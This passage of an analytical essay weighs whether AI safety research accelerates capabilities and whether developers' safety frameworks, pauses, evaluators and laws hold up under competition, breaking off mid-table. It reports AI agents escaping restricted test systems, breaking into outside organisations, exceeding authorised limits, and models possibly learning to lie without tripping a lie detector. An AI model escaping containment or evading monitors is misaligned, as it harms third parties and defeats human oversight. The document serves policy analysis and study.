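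Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently, and that one has to weigh the harm against the good. This is a fair answer, but it limits his defence, because if commercial developers were about to invent RLHF, the safety benefit of having it early shrinks along with the harm. He concedes that some of the work could have waited. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

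### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano thinks his critics would have a better case against safety-minded people who helped train large language models in the first place. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei, who oversaw safety work there, wanted to try human feedback on something less artificial than a simulated robot. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak for that, so he worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger ones.

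Amodei's teams also studied how a model's performance depends on its size. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, published "scaling laws" for language models. When data and computing power are plentiful, a model's error in predicting the next word is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is its number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16 per cent, and the step from GPT-2's 1.5 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion should cut it by about 30 per cent. Before paying to train a larger model, a company can use these laws to estimate how much better it will predict text, though not which new abilities it will have. Such estimates make a very large investment easier to justify.

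According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was building for OpenAI, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. Amodei argued that building larger models as fast as possible, but not releasing them immediately, would help safety. OpenAI would then have a lead over less careful rivals and could use the time to make the models safe.

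OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to outside developers the next month. Scaling had already helped OpenAI raise money. Hao reports that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won over Bill Gates, the last senior sceptic at Microsoft, before the company invested $1 billion. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, though most rivals held back until ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had already brought DeepMind a memo that argued for scaling.

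Many of the ideas would have existed without safety researchers. Google invented the transformer, Radford's early work was unrelated to alignment, and researchers at Baidu published similar scaling laws in 2017. It is harder to name anyone else who would have devoted an entire supercomputer to scaling in 2019. Richer companies chose not to, and even colleagues at OpenAI wanted to go more slowly. So the case that safety-minded people changed the timing is stronger for GPT-3 than for RLHF.

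Whether this helped safety depends partly on how much researchers need powerful models. Christiano expects most useful safety work to come when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the opposite view, that researchers can do most of the important work with theory or with older models such as GPT-2. Christiano's more ambitious methods failed on small models, which counts against this view, at least for those methods. But safety researchers benefit from larger models only if they have time to study them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of ability.

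*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* replies to people who argue that more capable AI will do safety research itself. It argues that the bottleneck is more likely to be trust than ability. An AI system that flatters its users or ignores its instructions is a poor choice for checking its successors, however capable it is.

### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. This could help them catch a model that is hiding its aims, but it could also show engineers how to build a more capable one. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. A group at Stanford then used a test based on this mechanism to find out why a rival design to the transformer performed worse, and improved that design.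 It has not replaced the transformer in the leading chatbots, so the induction heads research probably sped up AI only slightly in this way.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, give safety researchers and governments warning of dangerous abilities, but they also give developers a target. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities would help people advance dual-use abilities (those with both harmless and harmful uses), offsetting the gain in safety.

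### Do safety tests measure safety?

A model may do better on a safety test only because it has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by giving 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. It used principal component analysis to find the single score that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. It then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety tests.

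| Test | Intended to measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Ways of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisor | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
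| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. The four tests at the top of the table therefore measure much the same thing as an ordinary ability test, and a company could use them to present a bigger model as a safer one. The tests with negative figures, on which more capable models did worse, measure how a model tends to behave, while ETHICS measures what it knows. But Ren and colleagues warn against using such distinctions to predict which tests will track capability.

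These correlations show that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research made models more capable. But they suggest that a grant to improve TruthfulQA scores might mostly pay for accuracy, which developers want anyway.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 39 safety tests and 17 capability tests. Safety tests that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on the BBQ test, which companies often report as their only measure of bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

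*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the test's main score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came top of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can look safe.

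None of these studies measures how much a given piece of safety research adds to capability. One version of that question is how often reducing a model's false statements also makes it better at scheming, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) leaves to future research. Christiano's general reason to expect small effects is that safety researchers are a small part of the field and few of them are trying to speed it up. He accepts that the details of a particular case could overturn this, and GPT-3 may be such a case.

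### Could safety make the eventual failure worse?

Research could make AI safer without improving any product and still do harm, according to an argument by three philosophers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her to climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They think AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

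- Premise 1: A serious AI failure will happen. (They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- Premise 2: The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Premise 3: We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
- Premise 4: We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

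An optimist rejects Premise 1 and hopes to prevent failure altogether. But preventing most failures isn't enough if the remaining one is much worse. If a safety measure replaces a certain failure with a possible one that is ten times as bad, it must have at least a 90 per cent chance of preventing the later failure. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as the smallest failure that counts, so the chance of it would have to be below 1 in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and equipment, and causing damage takes less precision than preventing it. Even if AI strengthened our defences as quickly as it increased the danger, the defences could fall behind for a while through bad luck, and by then the stakes would be enormous.

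Premise 2 looks weaker if people can limit the damage, as a net below the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this sometimes works. For example, handles in the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They expect limiting the damage from a very powerful AI to be even harder than preventing it, and worry that some of these measures would also delay the failure until AI was stronger. As for Premise 4, somebody might have a duty to act, for example because of a promise, even when they expect a worse outcome. Cappelen and colleagues think relying on this would be desperate, and they are probably right.

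The best objection is that AI developers might fix the fault after a first failure and carry on, unlike a climber who breaks her ankle and goes home. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first successful attack will then be deadlier. In the same way, preventing a small AI failure saves lives if the large one is coming regardless. They respond that the small failure might frighten people into preventing the large one, and that AI which seems safe attracts more funding.

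This response is plausible. Accidents helped hold back nuclear power for decades, and Amodei cited an attack by OpenAI's agents as one reason for proposing a slowdown. But it changes the argument to one that safety measures do harm by removing warnings, and people can get warnings in other ways, such as from near misses that developers publish. Critics similarly complain that RLHF hides a model's faults without fixing them. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that developers without it would have hidden the faults with cruder methods.

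The argument also does not apply to some safety measures. A limit on how powerful AI may become would reduce the harm a failure could cause, so Premise 3 does not cover it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions.

### What makes research mainly about safety?

RLHF differs most clearly from work that mainly helps safety in that it fixes faults customers notice. A chatbot that ignores instructions annoys its users on the first day, whereas a model that behaves well under testing and badly later might sell well until it did something terrible. Christiano now favours research on models that "know" something they aren't telling people, and on tasks whose results humans can't easily judge. Even this kind of work can advance capabilities. He would also like researchers to build small examples of treacherous AI to study,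 but a commenter objected that making the examples realistic would require more capable agents.

The effect of a result also depends on how people use it. Suppose researchers find a signal inside a model that shows when it is lying. The signal mainly helps safety if a company uses it only to detect lies. If the company instead trains the model to keep the signal low, the product may improve because the model lies less. But the model may also learn to lie without raising the signal, which would make the detector less reliable.

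Commercial value can be useful because it gives companies a reason to use safety research. For this reason, a comment on *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* favors alignment work that improves products. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* describes the danger of safety methods that slow a company down. If no law requires such a method, careful companies will adopt it and fall behind, leaving a more reckless company in the lead. The use of safety research that doesn't improve the product therefore depends on companies choosing to accept the disadvantage, or on someone making them.

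## Have companies' own safety promises held under competition?

Frontier developers have publicly promised to accept some of this disadvantage. These promises rest on Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading developer's precautions, partly to avoid losing staff. Once most of the industry has adopted a precaution, a government can require it of everyone without much opposition, so no company gains by dropping it.

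But rivals might copy only the easy precautions. The leading developer might also abandon a precaution that becomes burdensome, and its rivals could then do the same.

### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which safeguards or delays particular dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic published the first from a major developer, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These policies have an if-then form. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must delay release until the model is protected against misuse and theft.

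OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. By early 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had done so, and xAI had published a draft. Anthropic (2026) describes its goal as offering an example for other companies to draw on, and the dates are consistent with other companies having followed it. But METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had also promoted the idea in 2023, and the British government asked developers for their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit that November. Anthropic's example probably made frameworks spread sooner, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of this outside pressure.

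The frameworks did affect some releases. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with a new version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks by itself, and neither company had to withhold a product to keep its promises.

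Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that few employees could do this, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model. This may be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic had also admitted to minor lapses in the policy's first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

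### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. Each clause is reasonable by itself, since one company's caution achieves little if another creates the same danger. But together they mean that one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

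Anthropic went furthest in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

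Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if a careful developer stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose, much as the rulers in Dafoe's theory adopt a technology because they foresee what they would lose by refusing it.

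Some promises to delay remain, mostly for "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
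| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The last row turns the idea of a race to the top into a rule. The other two rows cover a race that Anthropic is clearly winning and a race in which everyone is careful. They leave out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. Under the first promise, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which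 situation it is in.

An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and blames Anthropic for this. One commenter quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it strange to read this as a promise to delay only if others did. Another pointed out that the same description discussed escape clauses and relied on governments to make the commitments binding.

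If Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure anyway, saying so in advance is more honest. But the promise was useful even before it was tested, because rivals, employees and legislators could cite it as proof that a leading company would accept such a rule. Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards the old promise. In April it clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and by July the policy stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time.

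In the same week, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours, as the futility claim would lead us to expect. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its terms left wide room for military use. Consumers then sent Claude to the top of Apple's download charts, which the futility claim does not explain. Anthropic lost one customer by refusing and gained others, as the race to the top requires, though a surge of downloads is worth much less than the Pentagon's trust.

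### How outsiders score the companies

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight safety promises they had made to the White House two years earlier. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only about half that available. Companies did worst on protecting models from theft, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored nothing. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Its rivals would still get little reassurance, though, from a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

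Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a broader assessment that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public information, plus survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Every company did worst on preventing AI from escaping human control.

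These grades reflect the reviewers' standards more than the companies' promises. The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk, several reviewers share its concerns, and one of its founders, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who let customers run and modify models themselves. But the reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anyone can check this by comparing versions of the policies, and it is clearly true of Anthropic. The companies had copied each other's frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 they were all loosening the most demanding part.

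### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

Whether a company keeps its promise also depends on who inside the company can enforce it. In 2023, OpenAI had an unusual structure in which the board of its nonprofit controlled the business, owed its duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

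On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They were Sutskever, Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to accept unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

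OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Most of the company's value lay in its staff, and they threatened to leave for a richer company that was ready to employ them all. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion. Competition therefore limited the board even though no investor had a vote. The staff could have made the same threat if the directors had ordered a halt to training instead.

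It is less clear that the episode was about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors explained their decision so poorly at the time that employees had little reason to side with them. A board that could point to a failed safety test might keep more of its staff. The episode shows that a board's formal control can be weak, but not how a company would respond to a well-explained decision to stop.

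OpenAI has since given a safety committee of its board the power to hold back a release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Anthropic's board only has to consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the trust had no veto over version 3.0. Neither arrangement has yet been tested in a public conflict with investors.

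### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training without being forced to by anyone outside the company and without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company was moving resources towards safety.

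The pause lasted two weeks for training aimed at products the company was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, so this is the best example of a framework slowing down the company that wrote it. The pause delayed work on the company's most important product by weeks but did not prevent its release.

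OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause produced security improvements in 11 days, which supports Amodei's view that a little time can help a lot if developers use it well.

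A few days before training resumed, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a finished product, at least for a while, which was a bigger sacrifice than either pause. But it released another flagship model in November, so its customers did not wait long for something new.

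Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems from test environments it had believed were sealed off. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outsiders and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, this did not depend on what rivals did, but it was probably less disruptive because it affected only part of Anthropic's training.

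These decisions count against the strongest version of the futility claim, that competition prevents a developer from holding back. OpenAI stopped twice in two months while Anthropic was level with it, and still had a leading model afterwards. But the companies were responding mainly to their own systems breaking into other people's computers, which exposes a developer to lawsuits, angry customers and regulators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has since opened an inquiry into the industry. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused for a couple of weeks. No frontier developer has publicly faced the much harder test of stopping for many months over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

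### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after the Hugging Face attack and days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the essay within 24 hours.

Most of what Amodei proposed depends on other people. He wants leading developers to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from the American government and other democracies. He also wants agreements with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists these from easiest to hardest, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. Amodei compares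 this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step without waiting for anyone, which was to give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a great idea and promised OpenAI would do it too. He also said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

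The calls for a slowdown had some financial cost. Shares in AI companies fell that week, and OpenAI delayed going public until at least 2027, citing its safety work. Anthropic continued preparing to go public, and the calls did not stop the run of flagship releases in November. Outside evaluation had made the most progress of any part of the plan.

### What became of the evaluators

Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator six days after the essay. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. It also notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that anyone who assesses a developer should have no other significant business with it.

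The arrangement with METR is more independent. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object when it does. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the publicity may have helped METR get better terms.

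OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this is a first phase, with more access to follow.

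In the clearest case of a race to the top in 2026, one company made an unusual promise and its closest rival matched it within a day or so. Both had outside assessors within ten weeks, though the rival delivered a weaker version. Using outside assessors is less of a burden than a delay, and neither company has promised to stop training if the assessors find something alarming.

### The White House accord

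On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up four kinds of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
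- A committee of independent directors that receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord followed months of incidents and growing demands for regulation. The president preferred what he called self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Chinese developers are not part of it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

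The accord's advantage is that everyone signed at once. Companies that had been slower to invite outside scrutiny, such as Meta and xAI, have now promised an external audit, and a signatory that hires an auditor knows its main American rivals have agreed to do the same. The accord achieved this by requiring very little of the companies, none of which has to delay or withhold a model.

On 3 December, the companies met officials and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

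### METR's first findings at Anthropic

METR began a separate review of Anthropic before Amodei published his essay. It studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the results, which came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow this down in the next 12 months, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to less well-specified work.

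METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish, the Anthropic executive responsible for the policy, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Speeding up other developers is a real danger, and one that safety research can create. But without the removed evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement.

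METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Version 3.0 introduced these reports as part of a new system of public accountability, and Anthropic promised they would be candid. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody outside the company could have known this without access to the private data.

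A doubling of speed is close to the threshold at which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay would start to matter. But METR compared the company's pace with the previous year, not with 2018 to 2024, so the doubling does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also found the threshold hard to define. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it decided not to count AI tools that only keep overall progress from slowing down. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands. Even if Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold, its promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI is level with Anthropic and xAI failed the July assessment, so neither condition seems likely to be met.

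## What have public campaigns and laws achieved, and what did they provoke?

Companies' own promises have mostly stopped short of long delays, so people outside the companies have tried to impose restraint through an open letter, state laws and international summits. Critics say that developers carried on regardless, and that these efforts provoked a well-funded industry lobby and may yet draw governments into the race.

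### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the limit could apply to training runs above a computing threshold, which would affect only a few companies and leave existing products alone. The institute believed that these companies would like to pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve the pressure. In the terms of Grace's model, it saw the race as an assurance game.

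More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk. Few of the early signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them and received contributions from 37. Almost none had much hope that developers would stop for six months. They mainly hoped to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give developers an excuse to be careful. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had signed although he disagreed with almost every line. The sample is small and may not be typical, but Max Tegmark, one of the letter's organisers, also told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop.

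AI companies did not pause when the open letter asked them to. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). This may not have been even partial compliance, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and may have had no reason to start on its successor yet. Altman also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. By June, Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model, The Decoder (2023) reported. Musk had registered xAI in the month the letter came out. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. A year after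 the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

Benjamin Kuipers, another signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to keep to it. The letter gave companies no way to check whether their rivals had stopped, and a company lost little by ignoring the letter.

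The letter may have had more effect on public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and mentions the worried voters, White House safety promises and hurried regulations that followed. But ChatGPT had appeared four months before the letter, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in news coverage of AI after its release, so much of the alarm would probably have come anyway. Some of the work on regulation also came before the letter. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, and France proposed extending it to general-purpose models around mid-2022, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The Bletchley Park summit is more likely to have been an effect of the letter, because the British government announced it in June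 2023. But the prime minister had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and they may have influenced him more.

Aguirre told Axios that China's system of approving chatbots before release proved governments could slow AI if they wanted to. The system shows that governments can delay a product, but a company can keep training stronger models while it waits for approval.

Gizmodo (2023) described the supposed six-month pause as "more like a firing gun". Companies did rush ahead in those months, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused it. Microsoft had already agreed in January to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and in February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today". Other critics complained that the letter exaggerated what existing models could do, which might have helped to advertise them. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded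 an AI company, thought the letter's organisers had lost credibility with developers by implying that nobody else cared about humanity. Either the exaggeration or the lost credibility could have done some harm, but nobody has shown that the letter led a company to invest more or a developer to take less care.

### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

Six months after the letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been a lot of talk but no new laws. The most ambitious American attempt at such a law was SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety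 plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just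 as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores, which included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

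| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and follow one | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
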